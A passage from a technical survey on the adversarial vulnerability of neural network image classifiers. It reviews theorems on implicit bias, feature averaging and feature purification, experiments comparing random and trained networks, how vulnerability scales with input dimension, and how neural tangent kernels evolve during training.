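where vⱼ is the output weight, the λᵢ are nonnegative, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on at xᵢ and 0 if it is off. Let u = Σ yᵢxᵢ. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, wⱼ·u has the same sign as vⱼ for every neuron with a nonzero weight vector. Moving a positive example against u therefore lowers the input to each neuron that supports the prediction and raises the input to each neuron that opposes it. Some opposing neurons may be off at first, but the proof limits how far below zero their inputs can be. The first part of the perturbation brings them all to zero, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.

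The attack direction u depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works, up to sign, on every example and on every network that gradient flow could reach. This may help explain why perturbations transfer between trained networks. Two random networks share no such direction.

The perturbation is of order 1/√n relative to the input's norm. A linear model fitted to n labels on nearly perpendicular inputs has the same adversarial distance at its training inputs. Gradient flow therefore leaves the network no more robust than a linear model, although other weights would make it more robust.

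For random inputs, the limit on n is of order √d/ln d, which allows only about five examples when d = 784. An extension permits larger datasets if the examples with output exactly ±1 satisfy the same conditions. In simulations with up to d^1.5 random examples, at least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and a small perturbation along one direction still flipped the classification of all of those. The theorem also covers only training inputs.

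### Clustered data and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and to training sets much larger than d. The data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres have norm √d and are nearly perpendicular. All inputs in a cluster have the same label. The network, losses and KKT conditions are the same as in Vardi and colleagues' theorem.

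With at least k ln²d training examples, which is enough to include every cluster, any KKT point classifies new inputs accurately with high probability. This holds for any number of neurons, so there is no harmful overfitting. But if both classes contain a constant share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the prediction at almost every new input. There is a two-layer ReLU network that classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

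A linear classifier gives the intuition. The weight vector (1/d) Σ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, separates the data with outputs of size about 1. Its length is √(k/d) because it is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, so a perturbation of only about √(d/k) can change the predicted label. Near a given input, the robust network is sensitive only to the direction of that input's cluster. Frei and colleagues showed that the trained ReLU network, although nonlinear, is also sensitive to all k directions.

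A classifier can be both accurate and robust on the same data. If the clusters are tight, one that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate, and fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d.

The separation condition requires either tight clusters or a very high dimension d. If the coordinates within each cluster have standard deviation 1, the condition allows two perpendicular clusters only when d is above about 1.4 million. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, it allows about 300 perpendicular clusters at the dimension of a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

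### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions restrict the trained network but do not fully determine it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that when training starts from very small weights, every important neuron ends up pointing toward either the average of the positive cluster centres or the average of the negative ones. The network would then learn the two classes but not the clusters within them.

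They traced this to the start of training. While the weights are tiny, the neurons change direction much faster than they grow. A neuron with a positive output weight turns toward

Σ yⱼ cos^(p−1)(μⱼ, w) μⱼ,

where the sum covers the clusters that activate it and p = 1 for the ReLU. Every positive cluster then pulls equally hard, whether or not the neuron is already close to it. Suppose a neuron has cosine 0.6 with one positive centre and 0.3 with another. Equal pulls add the same amount to both components, so their ratio shrinks toward 1 and the neuron approaches the average.

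*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture in a similar setting, where the clusters have exactly perpendicular centres of norm √d and standard Gaussian noise. Only the first layer is trained, by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with small initial weights and a width proportional to k. After a finite number of steps, every neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres in its class. The network then classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but its accuracy is nearly zero under perturbations of order √(d/k).

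This analysis follows the network through training, so it does not rely on convergence to a KKT point, which can be extremely slow. However, it requires strong assumptions, including that d is at least of order k¹⁰. With ten clusters and a constant of 1, d would have to be at least 10 billion. The effect does not seem to require such a high dimension, since Li and colleagues observed it in simulations with ten clusters and d = 3,072.

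### Changing what training learns

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation so that training favours individual clusters. Their polynomial ReLU replaces σ(w·x) with σ(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1). For p = 3, a centre's pull is proportional to the square of its cosine with the neuron. The centre with cosine 0.6 then pulls four times as hard as the one with cosine 0.3, so the neuron moves toward the closer centre. For p = 2, it pulls only twice as hard, which matches the ratio of the cosines, so neither centre gains an advantage.

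In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved only that, on a simplified dataset, the early dynamics favour individual centres. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved convergence for any p above 2. They trained both layers by gradient flow on the squared loss, with small initial weights, an equal number of examples from each cluster and little spread within clusters. The orthonormal centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2 on both classes. The trained network withstands perturbations almost that long, even though it was trained without adversarial examples.

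More detailed labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues trained a ReLU network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, then combined its outputs into a prediction of the original two classes. With cross-entropy loss and otherwise similar assumptions, each neuron learns one centre, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d. The bias of gradient descent favours robustness here, but the labels alone do not guarantee it. Li and colleagues constructed another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

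It is unclear how well perpendicular clusters describe real data. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for approximate clusters in the features of pretrained networks, where this structure is more plausible than in raw pixels.

### Feature purification

Adversarial training can also change the features a network learns. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss on data from a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few of many features. After ordinary training, a typical neuron has learned a useful feature plus a dense mixture, a small amount of nearly every other feature.

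The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular features of length 1 and the mixture contains 0.01 of each, so its length is also 1. An input made of 25 features with coefficients ±0.2 has length 1, and its inner product with the mixture is typically about 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes that inner product by 0.1, ten times as much. Ordinary training therefore creates little pressure to remove the mixture, but an attacker can exploit it.

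Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the useful features. Training against a simple gradient attack is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. They also proved that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's own NTK model cannot be robust to perturbations of that size, however they are trained. Robustness on these data therefore requires the features to change. This is consistent with the robustness result for the NTK model with an even activation, because that result concerns sensitivity on different data.

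Experiments on deeper networks suggested that the upper layers also need purifying. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers at weights from adversarial training and trained the remaining layers on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 0%, even though the frozen features were robust.

Even with fixed features, adversarial training can find the best predictor for some data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies two-layer linear transformers, which infer a linear classifier from the examples in their input. When every weight matrix except one in the last layer is fixed at the identity, training that matrix is a convex problem, and gradient flow on the adversarial loss approaches the best possible robust error. Allen-Zhu and Li's impossibility result does not apply, because a linear classifier is enough for this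 task.

### Near-linearity and learned features

The table compares the main theorems, all for two-layer networks. Inputs or cluster centres are rescaled to norm √d, and constants and logarithms are omitted.

| Result | Weights trained | Data | Loss | Perturbation that flips the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First layer, small movements | Any | Any | 1 |
| Melamed and colleagues | First layer | In a linear subspace | Logistic | Size of the output, if ℓ is proportional to d |
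| Vardi and colleagues | Both layers | Nearly perpendicular examples | Logistic or exponential | √(d/n), at training inputs |
| Frei and colleagues | Both layers | Nearly perpendicular clusters | Logistic or exponential | √(d/k) |
| Li and colleagues, class labels | First layer | Perpendicular clusters | Logistic | √(d/k) |
| Li and colleagues, cluster labels | First layer | Perpendicular clusters | Cross-entropy | √d |
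| Min and Vidal, polynomial ReLU | Both layers | Tight perpendicular clusters | Squared | √d |

Random networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, whatever the data, but a trained network can be nearly linear and still robust. For example, the robust network with one neuron per cluster is exactly linear around each cluster centre, but its gradient there points along the vector to that centre, so an attacker must cancel a large part of the input to change the prediction.

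The gradient's direction also indicates how far training has gone. In a bias-free ReLU network, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input estimates the distance to the decision boundary, relative to the input's norm. For random weights, this cosine is about 1/√d. In a feature-averaging network, the gradient along the attack is a signed sum of all k cluster centres, including the input's own, so the cosine is about 1/√k. With ten clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, an attacker must change a cluster centre by 32% of its norm, compared with 1.8% for a random network. In a network with one neuron per cluster, the figure is about 71%.

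"Non-robust" therefore means something weaker in the theorems about clusters than in those about random networks. A network that averages its features can be much more robust than it was before training and still be far less robust than the data allow. It is as fragile as a random network only if the number of clusters is comparable to the input dimension.

The two causes also need different remedies. Very small initial weights remove the random gradient perpendicular to the data, but Li and colleagues assume such weights and still find feature averaging. Adding layers may not help either. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that a four-layer ReLU network also failed to become robust, while a two-layer network with the polynomial ReLU came close to the optimum.

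## Experiments comparing random and trained networks

If an attack flips a network's output at distance r, the adversarial distance is at most r, so experiments can confirm the vulnerability bounds directly. A failed attack doesn't establish a robustness guarantee, because a better attack might succeed. Experiments can support such a guarantee only indirectly, when many strong attacks all stop working at about the predicted distance. Comparing random and trained networks carries a further risk, since the same attack may work better on one kind than on the other.

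### Attacks on random networks

Bubeck and colleagues tested their one-step attack on ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width. For each architecture, they drew 100 random networks and attacked each at 100 random inputs of norm √d. They searched for the smallest η, up to 20, for which moving the input by η times the gradient flipped the output's sign. In two-layer networks, the attack succeeded on every input once d and the width both exceeded about 50. In deeper networks, it did so only at larger values of d and width.

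This success rate does not show that the perturbations were small. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, the gradient's norm is about 0.71, so a step with η = 20 has length 14, which is twice the norm of an input with 50 coordinates. The average of the smallest successful η is better evidence. Both this average and the gradient norm stayed roughly constant as d and the width grew, while the input's norm grew as √d. For two-layer networks, the theory predicts an average η of about 1.1, or a step of length 0.8. The averages leave out inputs for which no step worked, but such inputs occurred only in small networks. For example, the output of a network with a single hidden neuron can never change sign.

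De Palma and colleagues measured the distance from images to their closest adversarial examples in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Their main test used a residual network with three blocks of 32, 64 and 128 channels. For each input size d, they drew 200 random networks and attacked each at 10 images with pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran four kinds of attack for ℓ1 and three each for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, varied the attacks' settings, and kept the closest adversarial example they found. From about d = 100 upward, the median distance grew as √d in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and fell as 1/√d in ℓ∞, as predicted. A fully connected network and two convolutional ones gave similar results.

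The theorem assumes infinite width, but the fully connected network had only two layers of 100 neurons, so the scaling seems to hold at modest widths. The experiments did not test how the distance depends on the architecture factor M. One of the convolutional networks pooled the image twice, which gave M = 4 at every input size, so M could not affect the scaling.

### The same attacks after training

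De Palma and colleagues then trained the residual network on two binary tasks. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. Test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 82.5% on CIFAR-10.

After training on MNIST, the median ℓ1 distance was close to that of a random network for digits but smaller for images of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance by a factor of about three for both photographs and random images. De Palma and colleagues suggested that digits on a uniform black background are easier to place far from a decision boundary than photographs taken from many angles. They also noted that the CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with training accuracy 16 percentage points above test accuracy, and may have relied on noise-like signals.

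The distribution of distances to the nearest adversarial example was also partly the same in trained networks as in random ones. For a random network, the share of inputs with an adversarial example within distance r grows in proportion to r when r is small. De Palma and colleagues attacked 250 trained networks on 20 images each and found this linear growth over most of the range for random images. For training and test images, growth was not linear at the smallest or largest distances. The networks classified most real images confidently, so few lay very close to a decision boundary.

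Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to separate odd digits from even ones. They rescaled each image to norm 28, so that the theory's distance scale ‖x‖/√d equals 1, and trained networks of depth 2 to 8 with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. Gradient descent starting from 1,000 images found adversarial examples, most of them a few units away. Daniely and Schacham's theorem does not cover these networks, because training changed their weights and the hidden layers do not get narrower with depth.

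A random network would have a median distance of about 0.67 units, so a few units is several times larger. Training may have increased the distance, or gradient descent may have missed closer adversarial examples. Three units would be 11% of the input's norm, which is between the 3.6% scale for random weights and the 32% for a network that averages the features of ten perpendicular clusters, though MNIST digits do not form such clusters.

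The two experiments show that ordinary training on small images can leave the adversarial distance within about a factor of ten of its value in a random network. They cannot show how the distance scales with d, because √d is only twice as large for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST, and the predicted difference in relative distance is smaller than the threefold effect of training on CIFAR-10. The tasks, images and amount of overfitting also differ.

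The direction of the CIFAR-10 result, that trained networks are less robust than random ones, is fairly secure. Weaker attacks on the trained networks would have made them look more robust, so they would not explain the difference. The difference could come from weak attacks on the random networks, but the distances those attacks found followed the predicted scaling.

### The theory's scale in pixel values

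The scale ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square value of the input's coordinates. For photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, it is about 0.5 at any resolution, because enlarging a photograph increases ‖x‖ and √d by the same factor. It is closer to 0.33 for MNIST images, which are mostly black.

The theory therefore predicts that a typical random network changes its decision after an ℓ2 change of about 0.5, for both a CIFAR-10 image and a large photograph. The change is much harder to see on the large photograph because it is spread over many more pixels. In ℓ∞, the median distance for a random linear classifier is about 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, or two steps of an 8-bit encoding. At 224 × 224 pixels it is about 0.3/255, which is less than one step.

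Researchers usually test robustness to ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, which happens to equal the theory's scale. For ℓ∞ attacks, they commonly use a radius of 4/255 or 8/255. If every pixel changes by the full amount, these attacks have ℓ2 lengths of 0.87 and 1.74. The table shows how often an attack of each size would flip the output of a random linear classifier that receives raw pixel values.

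| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Largest ℓ2 length | Share of images whose class changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.87 | 83% |
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 1.74 | Over 99% |

Networks trained without adversarial examples do no better. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that a conventionally trained ResNet-18 had almost no accuracy left on CIFAR-10 under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Nearly every test image that it classified correctly must therefore have had an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.87, which is 1.7 times the theory's scale. This upper bound is consistent with De Palma and colleagues' finding that training on CIFAR-10 reduces the distance.

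The comparison is approximate for two reasons. First, ResNet-18 chooses among ten classes, and a perturbation counts if it reaches any of the other nine. Second, engineers usually subtract the average pixel value before feeding an image to a network. The relevant norm is then the shifted image's, which for CIFAR-10 lowers the scale from about 0.5 to about 0.25 in the original pixel units.

### Does vulnerability grow with resolution?

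Testing the scaling law requires networks trained at several input dimensions. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. They enlarged the images by copying adjacent pixels, which added no information. All the networks had the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure.

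They fixed the permitted change per pixel, ε, and asked how much it could raise the classification loss. To first order, the increase is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. They showed that this norm grows as √d for random ReLU networks, with or without convolutions, so the effect of a fixed ε grows at the same rate. This is another form of the 1/√d law for the ℓ∞ distance.

The growth persisted after training. On test images, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient rose linearly with √d and the networks became more vulnerable, but their accuracy on clean images did not depend on resolution. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range. For comparison, an attack of this size would change a random linear classifier's prediction on about 6% of images at 32 pixels per side and 43% at 256. Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with enlarged MNIST images support the same conclusion.

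The loss gradient alone would be weak evidence, because multiplying a network's outputs by a constant changes the gradient but not the predicted class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore measured the share of attacks that changed the predicted class as well. This share also rose with resolution.

A network could classify the enlarged images without becoming more fragile by averaging each block of copied pixels and then applying a classifier trained at 32 pixels. Ordinary training did not find such a solution, but adversarial training with PGD came close. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased the strength of adversarial training, vulnerability grew more slowly with dimension and eventually stopped depending on it. Clean accuracy began to fall at about the same strength. The best available trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then essentially the same at every resolution.

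They repeated the experiment with photographs that were detailed to begin with. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12, which gave about 80,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels. They then shrank these to lower resolutions. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. But this time adversarial training achieved a much better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped.

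In a separate experiment at the original resolution, with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of the loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, whichever training method had produced it. These changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.28, about half the theory's scale. The result suggests that first-order effects dominate over such distances, as they do in random networks, but it does not prove that the gradient stays constant.

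As training continued, the gradients shrank on training images and grew on test images, and the gap widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, the gradients may regain properties like those they had at initialization. If so, theorems about robustness at the training inputs could miss much of the vulnerability at new ones.

These are the most direct tests of the scaling law in trained networks, and they support it for ordinary training. They cover only an eightfold range of √d and small convolutional networks, and changing the resolution also changes the image content within each filter's window. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) avoids resizing by keeping the input at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours and confining the perturbation to a subspace of chosen dimension m. For a random linear classifier, the part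 of the gradient in such a subspace has about √(m/d) of the full length. Restricting an attacker to 1% of the dimensions would therefore make the shortest successful perturbation ten times as long.

### How far training moves the kernel

The vulnerability of lazily trained networks follows from that of random ones, as Wang and colleagues proved for small weight changes. Whether this applies in practice depends on how far training moves a network from its initial neural tangent kernel. To measure the movement, researchers compute the kernel matrix K on a sample of images at different times and compare the matrices with

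S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This distance is zero when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it registers rotation but not growth.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) first examines wide two-layer networks trained at a small learning rate. The kernels of these networks stay close to their initial values. The kernel and the training data therefore determine the trained function, apart from the effect of the random initial output, so an attacker can calculate the function's gradient without the network's weights, even before training starts. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 cars and airplanes, these kernel gradients aligned closely with the real network's gradients throughout training. Attacks built from the kernel gradients worked about as well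 as attacks on the network itself, and both eventually drove accuracy to 0%.

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's prediction into one component for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Components with large eigenvalues, which training fits first, tended to be robust, while many that training fits later helped classification but were fragile. Keeping only the robust components did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. In the lazy regime, then, removing components cannot fix the fragility that comes from the kernel and the data.

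Networks trained in the usual way leave this regime. Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and computed the kernel on 500 training images. The kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Adversarial training produced a different kernel from ordinary training. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start.

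They then tested how much robustness each kernel could provide. They froze the kernel at a chosen epoch, subtracted the network's output at that point, and trained the linearized model from zero, so any robustness had to come from the frozen kernel and the second stage of training. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean images | Under PGD attack |
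|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ordinary | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| Initial | Adversarial | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1 | 41.4 |
| After ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2 | 57.5 |

Adversarial training with the initial kernel held fixed gave accuracy on clean images near the 10% expected from guessing. Conventional adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% on clean images and 51.8% under attack. The kernel must therefore change during training for the network to become accurate and robust.

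The 76.1% figure should be read with more caution, because PGD was designed for ordinary networks and, as Loo and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established how well it works against these linearized ones. An attack that follows poor gradients can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for random features that approximate the Laplacian kernel. Even small changes to the kernel can greatly affect robustness. After 10 epochs of adversarial training, a network with its kernel frozen had a robust accuracy of 62.1%. When the network instead continued training normally at a low learning rate, with its initial output still subtracted, the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014, but robust accuracy was 45.0%.

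Attacks on the initial kernel did not transfer to the fully trained ResNet-18. This is compatible with Tsilivis and Kempe's result, because their attacks targeted networks that had stayed near their initial kernels. The conventionally trained ResNet-18 was about as fragile as a random network, but it did not inherit the weaknesses of its initial kernel. Attacks on kernels from early in training, around the fifteenth epoch, transferred better than attacks on the final kernel. Loo and colleagues suggest that some of the finished network's fragility comes from features it used at that early stage.

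The two papers differ on how adversarial training affects the speed at which the kernel settles. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a deep convolutional network against attacks of size 8/255. Its kernel rotated farther than under ordinary training but settled much earlier. Under ordinary training, the kernel kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. Loo and colleagues found similar settling times for both kinds of training at 4/255, and slower settling under adversarial training at 8/255. The papers used different networks and training schedules, so the discrepancy may have several causes.

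The learning rate schedule may matter most for whether the kernel stays fixed. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracked the kernel through 200 epochs of adversarial training. The kernel barely changed between about epochs 10 and 100, then changed sharply after the learning rate dropped. A kernel that has stopped changing may therefore start again, and a proof that treats it as fixed from an early epoch would not cover the rest of training.

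### What robust accuracy can test

Adversarial training has produced networks far more robust than random ones at a fixed input size. RobustBench, a public benchmark, evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A 2019 model classified 59.53% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. CodeSOTA's 2026 listing, *Adversarial Robustness*, gives 66.1% for a 2021 model and 71.1% for a 2023 model, so the current best is at least 71.1%.

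At this radius, an attacker could change a random linear classifier's decision on more than 99% of images. If AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples, the median ℓ∞ distance for the 2023 model is above 8/255, more than four times the random value of about 2/255. Training can therefore increase the distance at a given d beyond the order-1/√d value for random networks. The distance may still scale as 1/√d after training, with a larger constant.

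Accuracy at one radius cannot show how adversarial distance scales with input dimension, because it measures only the share of images whose adversarial distance exceeds one value at one dimension. Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10 has a typical ℓ2 adversarial distance of 3% of the input's norm. This fits both a law of 1.7/√d, where d is the input dimension, and a constant distance of 3% at every resolution. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the first law predicts 0.4% and the second predicts 3%.

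Comparing published accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet does not help much either. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, its images contain different information, and researchers usually attack it with perturbations of size 4/255 rather than 8/255. They also use different networks for the two datasets. Any of these differences could hide an effect of dimension or be mistaken for one.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures the accuracy of defended networks on both datasets over a range of radii, which gives more information than a single radius. For iterative attacks, it uses a binary search over the permitted perturbation size. The resulting curve shows how adversarial distances vary across images, though the measured distances are only upper bounds. Curves for the same task at several resolutions, with the same training method and attack, would test the scaling law directly. A stronger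 attack could still lower every curve, and if it lowered them more at high resolution, the apparent scaling would also change.
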